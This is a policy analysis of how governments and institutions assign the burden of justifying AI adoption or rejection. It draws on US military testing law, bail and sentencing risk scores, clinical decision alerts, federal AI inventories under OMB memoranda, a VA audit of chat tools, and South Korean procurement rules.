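The board cannot waive a statute. Under the most important statute on military testing, in Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the early batches, until it completes operational testing. These are trials in realistic conditions by the kind of troops who will use the system. Simulation alone does not count, and the contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would in combat, for example as maintenance crew.

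A director of operational test and evaluation, independent of the people buying the weapon, must approve the test plans before testing begins. The director then reports to the secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The decision to begin full production must wait for that report.

The law requires the Pentagon to test a weapon and report the results, but the weapon does not have to pass. The Pentagon can buy it after a bad report if it is willing to defend the choice, and it can buy a great many before the report. The F-35 fighter reached full-rate production only in March 2024, when the manufacturer had already delivered about 1,000 aircraft, so any fault the operational tests revealed was by then present across a large fleet.

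Much military AI falls outside this statute, which applies to programmes above a certain cost. In 2019 Congress created a faster route for buying software, and software bought this way does not normally count as a major programme. Hegseth made that route the preferred one for software in March 2025. The law therefore requires operational testing for a new armoured vehicle but may not require it for an AI model that the Pentagon rents by subscription. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing director's office to 46 people, about half its previous size, though the director's legal duties stayed the same.

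Congress has begun to legislate duties specific to AI. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, and many are meant to speed up adoption. One requires a team to build a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. The board can't cancel this requirement. But the team's procedures will be department policy unless Congress enacts them, so the board could claim the power to waive them.

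Only Congress can amend the testing statutes, so neither Hegseth's memorandum nor the White House's order could change them. A 2026 Senate bill might weaken the testers' independence. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would permit a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. A summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk says the head of that command would become the main authority for operational tests of such systems. The officer responsible for using autonomous weapons would then also run the trials used to decide whether they are ready. The bill would also require rules on testing, verification and human oversight before prototyping, formal development or fielding.

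In October 2026 Hegseth proposed a similar organisation within the department, an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders have since set deadlines for it.

### The argument from rivals

The main argument for Hegseth's ranking of the risks is that an enemy may take advantage if armed forces delay a product, a danger hospitals don't face. CSIS supports this argument with evidence from the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A small drone can need three to six people to fly it, watch its sensors, prepare its payload and approve the strike, and jamming can cut its link to the pilot. A force whose drones could operate without that link would need fewer people and lose fewer drones. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not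 a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement.

CSIS reports both that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, though Russia is the closest. These claims are inconsistent, and the second makes the race look less urgent. CSIS's proposed remedy is also more cautious than the memorandum. CSIS wants the armed forces to experiment in their own training exercises before the next war and systematically evaluate where the systems fail.

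In the decision rule for testing, competition increases the harm from delay, but only for a system that works, since a faulty one does not help anyone catch up. Competition also increases the expected harm from a fault, because an enemy will look for it. Suppose that recognition software fails to identify tanks with a certain paint pattern, which appears in one of every 10,000 images. A test on 3,000 random images has about a 26% chance of including the pattern. An enemy who discovers the fault can paint every tank that way, and the software will then miss them all. Random trials are a poor defence against this, so the directive's requirement for adaptive opponents is valuable, and dropping it to save time would be risky.

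Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but argue that removing them was not enough, because the advantage goes to the force that uses a technology most widely rather than the one that fields it first. Troops who do not know where a model fails may trust it too much, or come to distrust it and work around it. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not increase its capacity to evaluate them to match. The White House order calls for rigorous testing and gives defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods. Kane and Chaudhry complain that it provides no money for the work.

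Orders to adopt AI quickly have also proved hard to carry out. Hegseth's memorandum set seven flagship projects, from drone swarms to AI assistants for office work, and required first demonstrations within six months. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed that deadline and made no statement about the projects' progress.

### An earlier preference for machines

In October 2000, Congress passed a law to speed up the adoption of an earlier military technology, unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. Section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001 set a goal that one-third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, should be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Nobody had to justify missing either goal, so the section expressed a preference rather than a presumption.

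Section 941 of the act for fiscal year 2007 went further. It told the secretary of defence to develop a policy on unmanned systems that included a preference for them in new programmes. For any programme to develop a manned system, the policy also had to require a certification that an unmanned system could not meet the programme's requirements. Descriptions of the section often suggest that it banned new manned systems without such a certification, but it imposed the requirement only through the policy.

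As written, this was a strong presumption for adoption. "Incapable" is a demanding standard, since a drone that could do the job only badly or at great expense might still be capable of it. But section 941 did not designate anyone to make the certification or check it. It also left the ordinary tests in place, so an unmanned aircraft that received this preference still had to pass them before full production.

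The armed forces missed the 2010 goal by a wide margin. In 2006 the Pentagon ended its joint Air Force and Navy programme for an unmanned combat aircraft, the obvious candidate to meet the goal. The Navy continued with an experimental jet, the X-47B, which landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The Navy then chose to develop an unmanned tanker instead of a bomber. The armed forces also missed the 2015 goal for ground vehicles.

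The certification rule left little public record. The Pentagon published a long-term plan for unmanned systems in 2007, but later developed new crewed aircraft, including the B-21 bomber and the F-47 fighter. Perhaps officials certified these programmes easily, since an aircraft's requirements can always include one that calls for a crew. A presumption of this kind is weak if the people who must justify an exception also write the requirements used to judge it.

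Unmanned aircraft rose from about 5% of all US military aircraft in 2005 to nearly a third by 2012. Most were small reconnaissance drones that soldiers launched by hand in Iraq and Afghanistan, where commanders badly wanted them. That demand seems to have contributed more to the increase than either section of law.

### Britain's rules on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence puts more of the burden on the team that wants to use AI. In November 2024 it issued its main rule, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which applies five principles the ministry adopted in 2022, covering human welfare, responsibility, understanding, bias and reliability. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks, refer the more serious ones to senior people, and plan how to test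 and monitor the system throughout its life.

The British rule covers AI across defence, including office software and tools that advise commanders, whereas the senior review in Directive 3000.09 covers only certain weapons. A British team that wanted to use software to rank targets would have to assess it even if a person approved every strike. The American directive is more exact about the weapons it covers, naming the officials who must approve them. Neither sets a general error rate or a minimum number of trials.

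The British government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 also called for a rapid shift towards autonomy and AI, citing Ukraine, as Hegseth's supporters do. The publication is ministry policy rather than an Act of Parliament, so a defence secretary who saw its checks as blockers could rewrite it without a vote.

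## Experiments on people who must justify accepting or refusing a recommendation

People who must justify refusing a recommendation should, in theory, accept more recommendations, including bad ones. Researchers have measured how some American judges and doctors responded to such a requirement. Most of the tools they used were checklists or pop-up reminders, which are far simpler than current AI, so the results are better evidence about the effect of requiring reasons than about the effect of the software.

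### Kentucky's bail judges

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant and phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether to require money bail. Employees have scored defendants on a checklist of risk factors, such as missed court dates and pending cases, since before 2011. In the version used from 2011 to 2013, up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Employees told judges the risk level but not the number of points.

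Discussing the risk level was optional until June 2011, when a law took effect that made it compulsory. The law also recommended release without money bail for every low-risk or moderate-risk defendant. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. This was an adopt-or-explain rule for individual users, like the one a newspaper reported for judges in China.

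*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013. A law that took effect during this period gave judges a recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk cases but not for high-risk ones, so the high-risk cases served as a comparison group. Before the law, judges waived money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly half.

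Some of the increase might have come from judges hearing risk levels they had previously ignored, although Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared cases just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points has nearly the same predicted risk as one with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the line than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because defendants just below the line had a lower risk label and fewer of them had a prior felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, so Albright attributes only the extra 6.2 percentage points or so to the recommendation. This is an increase of roughly 40% relative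 to the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail. Albright puts the effect at 30–40% for cases near the line.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the law recommended release. This is plausible because most of the judges already knew the risk level and learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. However, the recommendation and the duty to explain a refusal began together, so the estimate combines their effects, and a recommendation that judges could refuse without explanation might have worked almost as well.

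The law had much less effect on who left jail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Waiving bail for defendants who can afford it doesn't change how many people are in jail. The median judge also overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

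By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial gain had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). It also reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges for ignoring them. Megan Stevenson, the legal scholar who first studied the law, found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased slightly along with releases.

A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones. A reason as brief as "flight risk" does not show whether the judge applied the same standard to both groups.

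### Virginia's sentencing judges

In Virginia, judges must explain some departures from official recommendations but not others. The state's guidelines recommend a sentencing range for each felony, and a judge who goes outside it must write down why. Since July 2002, officials across the state have also calculated a risk score for many people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. A low score leads to a recommendation for an alternative, such as probation instead of jail. But a judge who gives the usual sentence anyway is still within the guidelines and doesn't have to explain.

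According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report*, judges stayed within the guidelines in 81% of 17,867 felony cases in the year to June 2025, but gave an alternative sentence to 49% of the offenders for whom the score recommended one. About a third of those who received an alternative went to jail instead of prison.

The duty to write a reason may explain part of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much. The guidelines for nonviolent offenders are based on the time similar offenders used to serve, and they allow a fairly broad range. Many judges would probably choose a sentence within that range anyway, whereas following the risk score means departing from their usual practice.

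The written reasons were often uninformative. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission could not identify a reason for 337 of 1,677 sentences below the guidelines or 284 of 1,924 above them, about 17% in total. (Other parts of its report give slightly different totals for departures.) The most common reason, both above and below the guidelines, was that the judge had accepted a plea agreement. Another common reason for leniency was "judicial discretion", which does not explain why the judge chose to be lenient.

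*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the effect of the risk score by comparing offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore changed decisions even though judges could refuse it without giving a reason. But it did not reduce the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

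Many refusals reflected a disagreement about the purpose of a sentence. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who rejected a recommendation in order to protect a 19-year-old may therefore have judged the risk correctly. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that if judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points relative to older offenders'. It rose by 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

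*Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's courts, found that only 42% of low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence in 2016, and that judges varied widely in their use of the risk score. One judge paid "very little attention" to the risk worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Most of the judges surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment.

If judges had been required to explain each refusal, the state could have learned about these shortages from its own forms. Instead, researchers had to conduct a survey. This is a good argument for an adopt-or-explain rule, provided that judges have time to write useful explanations and somebody reads them.

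### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

The clearest evidence on the duty to give reasons comes from a randomised trial of antibiotic prescribing that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other illnesses that the drugs cannot cure. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, explains that teaching doctors may not help if they already know the guidelines, so the researchers tried to change the doctors' incentives.

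Researchers gave all the doctors at 47 primary care practices some initial education and randomly assigned the practices to receive up to three interventions. The first made doctors write a justification in the patient's record, where colleagues could see it, when they prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that did not call for one. The second suggested alternative treatments, and the third sent doctors a ranking of their prescribing rates against those of their colleagues.

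Balbi's *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* reports that inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell from 23% to 5% of visits over 18 months in practices where doctors had to write a justification. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without any of the three interventions tested, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription*. The duty to justify therefore accounts for about 7 of the 18 points. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points for this effect.

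In the smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the prescribing rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the researchers found no significant link between any of the interventions and the fall. Without a control group, a hospital that introduced only the prompt and compared prescribing before and after could easily have credited the prompt with the whole improvement.

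The effect also depended on keeping the prompt. A 2017 follow-up found that a year after the prompt was removed, inappropriate prescribing had risen from about 6% to 10% in the practices that had used it, compared with about 12% in the control practices by then. The ranking of doctors had a more lasting effect, although it did not require anyone to write a reason. Similarly, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* found that in trials in children's medicine, accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

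In Meeker's trial, following the recommendation was usually the right choice, so a prompt that made doctors follow it more often improved their prescribing. A hospital could add the same prompt to a diagnostic AI system, requiring a written reason from any doctor who disagrees. Doctors would probably agree with the AI more often, but disagreeing would take the same extra work whether the AI was right or wrong.

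### What doctors write when they override an alert

Prescribing software often warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and many systems ask for a reason when they override a warning. The reasons are often brief. Tyken Hsieh and colleagues reported in 2004 that doctors at a Boston hospital overrode about 80% of allergy alerts. Their most common reason was that they were aware of the problem or would monitor the patient. Almost any doctor who overrides an alert could write this, so it does little to help reviewers find bad decisions or faulty alerts.

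Yet many of the decisions to override warnings were sound. Some patients suffered drug reactions after an override, but Hsieh and colleagues judged that the doctors had been clinically justified in prescribing the drugs. A doctor may give a short or routine reason only because they have already dismissed many irrelevant warnings that day. A hospital that counts overrides as evidence of careless doctors may miss that the software gives unnecessary warnings.

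A stricter rule can change what doctors do, but it can also block care that a patient needs. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians that tested an alert that was very difficult to override. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. Clinicians abandoned the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

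The alert worked as intended in most cases, and preventing dangerous bleeding may seem to justify four delays in treatment. The researchers found those delays because they were looking for them, whereas an ordinary hospital might record the abandoned orders as successes and never check whether some of the patients had needed the treatment.

### Whether people catch more of an AI's errors

To compare the two burdens directly, researchers would have to give people AI advice with known errors. They would randomly require some to justify disagreeing, others to justify agreeing, and the rest to justify neither. They would then count the bad recommendations people accepted and the good ones they rejected. None of the studies of judges and doctors did this, so the evidence on catching errors is less direct.

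The closest real case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The approval requirement therefore did not stop experienced staff from noticing errors. They had other information about each family, which a user who sees only the AI's output would lack.

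An older experiment suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people must justify. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer of the problems that the aid did not report. This duty was neutral because it applied whether or not they agreed with the aid. It gave them a reason to check the aid without making agreement the easier choice.

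Disagreeing with a recommendation can expose a professional to legal blame even if no rule requires an explanation. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had spotted the bleed, but only 50% did when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to go along with the AI, which fits Albright's account of Kentucky's judges. The experiment measured jurors' judgments, so it doesn't show whether this pressure would make radiologists read scans more accurately.

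*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before competitive elections, bail judges who were up for election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly after the vote. The greater pressure to follow recommendations made little difference to how many defendants committed crimes or missed court while awaiting trial.

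Discouraging overrides may still be justified if users are usually wrong to make them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A duty to explain overrides might reduce those mistakes, but it would also burden the other 10% of judges unless the court could identify them and treat them differently.

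People can make fewer mistakes overall while catching fewer of the AI's errors. In a simple example, users review 1,000 recommendations. With no duty to explain, they reject 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. A duty to justify refusals halves these rates to 30% and 5%. Accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one counts as one mistake.

| | AI is right 90% of the time | AI is right 80% of the time |
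|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught with no duty | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| AI errors caught when refusers must explain | 30 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Total mistakes with no duty | 130 | 160 |
| Total mistakes when refusers must explain | 115 | 180 |

With the more accurate AI, the duty prevents 15 mistakes because users reject fewer good recommendations. But it also halves the number of AI errors they catch. An institution that relies on overrides to find faults would receive fewer warnings, even as its overall results improved. It could offset this by auditing a random sample of accepted recommendations.

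A duty to justify rejecting an AI's advice may not reduce rejections of good and bad advice equally. Having to write a reason might make a careful user examine the evidence and reject more of the bad advice. Jennifer Lerner, Philip Tetlock and other psychologists who study accountability have found that people think more carefully if they learn before deciding that they must explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. They tend to agree with that person if they know what the person wants to hear, and to defend their decision if they have already made it. Both problems arise when a doctor has to fill in a form after rejecting the AI's advice and the form goes to a manager who wants more people to use the AI.

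### From individual users to institutions

The judges and doctors in these studies used tools that someone else had chosen. None of the experiments varied who had to justify adopting the tool, or measured how many cases an institution tested before introducing it. A hospital board, which decides over months with a budget and legal advice, may respond differently.

Virginia shows that a state's decision to adopt a tool can be quite separate from a judge's decision to follow it. The legislature asked for a feasibility study in 1994, and a pilot of the risk tool began in 1997. The National Center for State Courts, an outside body, evaluated the pilot, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission then ran a validation study before the statewide launch in 2002. After a later study of reoffending, the commission recommended replacing the tool with two more accurate ones. Virginia did all this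 testing even though its judges never had to justify ignoring the score. Kentucky's judges did have to justify a refusal, but their phone calls took place after the state had chosen its checklist.

Research on company boards comes closer to showing how organisations behave. Since the 1990s, Britain's corporate governance code has told listed companies to follow its recommendations, such as those on independent directors, or explain why not. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies that did not comply often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that more than 60% of the explanations across Europe were inadequate.

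The British code leaves shareholders to judge companies' explanations. A shareholder with a small stake gains little from reading them closely, so a company can often give a stock explanation without being challenged. A hospital or court that must explain why it has not adopted an AI system could do the same, unless the body that receives the explanation has the staff to question it and the power to reject it.

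However, some refusals are worth protecting. In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for reasons specific to their circumstances outperformed the others, including those that followed every recommendation. An official who judged boards only by how often they complied would have rated those companies lower.

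## Compliance records, audits and recalls of AI already in use

US federal agencies must explain in writing any decision that AI in a risky category needs no extra checks, much as British companies must explain departures from the governance code. The agencies also publish a yearly inventory of the AI they use, which shows how officials respond when they are required to justify a system. An audit of federal hospitals and the record of medical device recalls give some idea of what happens after deployment.

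### Two federal memoranda

In April 2025, White House budget director Vought issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs agencies to adopt AI faster but to presume that certain uses are high-impact unless an official explains in writing why they are not. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. The agency's chief AI officer can reverse the official's conclusion at any time, but may be lenient because the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI across the agency.

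If the label stands, the agency must test the AI and assess its impact before deployment. Afterwards it must monitor the AI, train its operators and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a human. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards or stop using the AI, so systems already in use could run for another year before agencies had to produce a record of testing.

Pilots are exempt from the safeguards, including testing and monitoring, if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies should still let people opt out when possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. Exempting pilots from testing makes some sense, because a pilot is itself a way of testing AI. But a pilot that nobody monitors produces little evidence. Vought also sets no maximum size or length for a pilot.

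An agency that wants to keep using a high-impact system without one of the safeguards needs a waiver. The chief AI officer must personally decide whether to grant it, based on a risk assessment of that system, and send the reasons and evidence to the budget office within 30 days.

M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). M-25-21 kept the waiver test but changed much else.

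| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that needs extra checks | AI that controls or significantly influences outcomes for rights or safety | AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Later human reviews | At least once a year, with new real-world tests | Periodic |
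| Pilots | Encouraged as the last stage of testing, with safeguards | Exempt if limited and certified |
| People affected by decisions about their rights | Notice of adverse decisions, a human alternative where practicable, and a way to appeal | A way to appeal where appropriate |
| Deadline for existing AI | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

The table does not show that M-25-21 dropped M-24-10's requirement to keep AI out of use when the evidence is weak or inconclusive. Under M-24-10, agencies could not use AI unless tests showed that it would achieve its expected benefits and that they had sufficiently reduced its risks. They also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. M-25-21 requires agencies to describe the expected benefits compared with existing processes, and to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate.

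Both memoranda still put the burden on the agency that wants to use AI. Comparing how agencies behave under each can show the effect of a stricter or looser standard, but not the effect of a presumption in favour of AI use.

### How agencies responded

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 69% more than the year before. The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Agencies labelled 445 uses, about 12%, as high-impact. In 2024 they applied the older rights and safety labels to 351 uses, or 16.5%.

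In agencies' AI inventories, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards such as testing, monitoring or appeals. That is a poor record, but it reflects only what agencies reported. An agency may have run a test without recording it, and an entry that records a test does not show how many cases the test included. Agencies also began publishing the inventories in January 2026, when they still had until April to comply.

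FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported another 110 uses in a new category for AI that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined was not. If all 445 high-impact uses had also come under the presumption, officials would have rebutted it about a fifth of the time. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 445 probably qualified under the general definition instead. The rebuttals may still have been justified, since the list of presumed uses is broad.

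Some downgrades look doubtful, though. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their high-risk label, while eight had gained one. The 32 included software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the downgrades, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But if the FBI software ranked a serious threat last, the threat could go unread for days, even if an agent makes the decision about every threat he or she reads.

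Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it would be much easier to establish whether AI plays any part in a decision. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover software that only finds a file for an official. Agencies short of technical staff would have to spread their testing across many harmless uses.

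As the April deadline passed, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their new inventories with the old ones (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had also retired four others or moved them back to a stage before deployment, which exempted them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The deadline seems to have taken some AI out of service, but the inventories do not show whether those systems had failed a test or just lacked the documents.

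The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools at its Oak Ridge laboratory. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review and the monitoring plan as incomplete.

Several large departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's agents use Mobile Fortify, a high-impact app, to identify people from photographs. Under the memorandum, agencies must stop any use that does not comply. Without an updated inventory, the public couldn't tell whether the app complied, and the department had not announced that it had stopped using the app. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more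 than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

Almost nobody requested a waiver. FedScoop found one in use, for software at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy had waived the software's independent review, but it didn't need the waiver because it had labelled the software not high-impact.

The difference in procedure can explain why there were 110 rebuttals and only one waiver. For a waiver, officials must concede that a system is high-impact and provide a risk assessment. For a rebuttal, they need only explain in writing why the system is not high-impact, and this removes every safeguard at once. Officials who want to avoid testing have little reason to choose the harder procedure. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board may receive more requests because it can waive requirements without a comparable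 written finding.

Judging agencies by their waivers would therefore make them seem to apply M-25-21 far more strictly than they do. It would be more useful for an outsider to compare a random sample of the 110 rebuttals with how staff actually use the software.

### Two ways to draft a clinical note

The VA runs hospitals for military veterans. Its staff can use two kinds of AI to draft patient notes, but the department applied the high-impact safeguards to only one. The department's watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, examined this difference in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

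The Department of Veterans Affairs is piloting an ambient scribe. It labelled the scribe high-impact and applied the full set of safeguards, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and training, even though the scribe could have been exempt under M-25-21 as a certified pilot.

The second kind is general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which staff may use with patient information. A doctor can paste in the transcript of an appointment and ask for a note. The department did not label these tools high-impact, so none of the safeguards were compulsory. It gave staff general training and tips but did not test the prompts they type into the tools.

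The inspectors found an app where staff had shared 135 prompts. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patients' care. These prompts show that staff used the chat tools for much the same work as the scribe, but not how often, and the department had no way to measure this. Interest was high, with 10,997 active users over 90 days on one internal discussion site for VA GPT.

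VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said that users were responsible for what they did with the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text. The inspectors' argument is stronger, because a doctor can open a page to see where a claim came from, but a symptom that a chat tool invents in a fluent note has no source to check.

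To illustrate the risk, the inspectors cited Elham Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical text. About 1.5% of the sentences contained something the AI had made up, and 44% of those fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If such errors were distributed randomly, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one serious fabrication before a clinician checked them. The VA's rate could be higher or lower, since it depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

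The department would have struggled to notice such errors. Its system for reporting mistakes and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year, but the inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. A wrong drug in a note would probably be recorded there as a medication error, with nothing to connect it to the software. The department also could not identify which existing notes AI had helped to write, so if someone had discovered that a popular prompt tended to omit allergies, it could not have found the affected patients.

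The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) patient safety centre asked in 2025 for an AI option in the reporting form, but got no formal decision. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The VA's national AI institute had three staff.

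The policy of adopting AI quickly seems to have contributed to the gap. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimise bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." That is a fair reading of Vought's memo, M-25-21, which tells agencies to let trained officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level. But the memo also presumes that AI used for patient diagnosis or treatment is high-impact. The leaders followed its preference for adoption and overlooked this presumption, which might have applied to the notes.

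The wording of the rule made this easier. M-25-21 attaches the presumption to a use, and a scribe has one obvious use, so somebody had to decide about it before the pilot. A general chat tool has no particular use when it is introduced, and staff find hundreds afterwards. The Department of Energy's Copilot tools may raise the same difficulty, which is probably common. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

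The VA provides the closest thing to a direct comparison in these records, because it handled two tools for similar work under different labels. The scribe, which was the labelled tool, got the testing, as the theory predicts for a burden on adopters. But it was also a specialised clinical product, and the VA might have tested it more thoroughly under any rule. The inspectors did not compare the two tools' error rates, so the audit does not show that the scribe's notes were safer.

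The department accepted two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. By April 2027, it plans to define permitted clinical uses for chat tools, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to them, and train staff to report AI errors. It had already given its patient safety centre a place on the committee that assesses AI after the January warning. The audit therefore led to some of the oversight that the label would have required from the start, but only after the tools were in wide use.

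### South Korea protects the buyer

South Korea favours AI in state procurement more strongly than the United States does. Its AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. An amendment requires state bodies to give priority to AI products when they buy goods or commission services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. This rule took effect on 21 July, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). If the purchase or use of an AI product causes a loss, the official responsible is not liable unless there was intent or gross negligence.

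The duty is to consider AI products first. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) mentions no duty to explain a decision to buy something else. If there is none, the rule is a strong preference rather than an adopt-or-explain rule. Under the draft decree, a product qualifies if an industry association confirms that it uses AI or the science ministry puts it on a list. The association's confirmation doesn't show that the product works, which is much harder to establish.

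The protection from liability could matter more than the priority rule. Brookings describes a risk-averse culture in US agencies, where even talented technologists may choose conventional products if they doubt that their superiors will support an experiment. An official who fears personal blame for a failed AI project may reject one that would help the public. The Korean clause removes much of that fear. It doesn't protect an official who buys a conventional product that fails, so it also makes AI the safer choice for the buyer's career. This resembles Albright's explanation for the behaviour of Kentucky's bail judges.

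Whether the clause discourages testing depends on what counts as gross negligence. If buying a hospital triage system without any trial counts, officials will want test results on file. If only extreme recklessness counts, they have little personal reason to pay for a test or wait for one.

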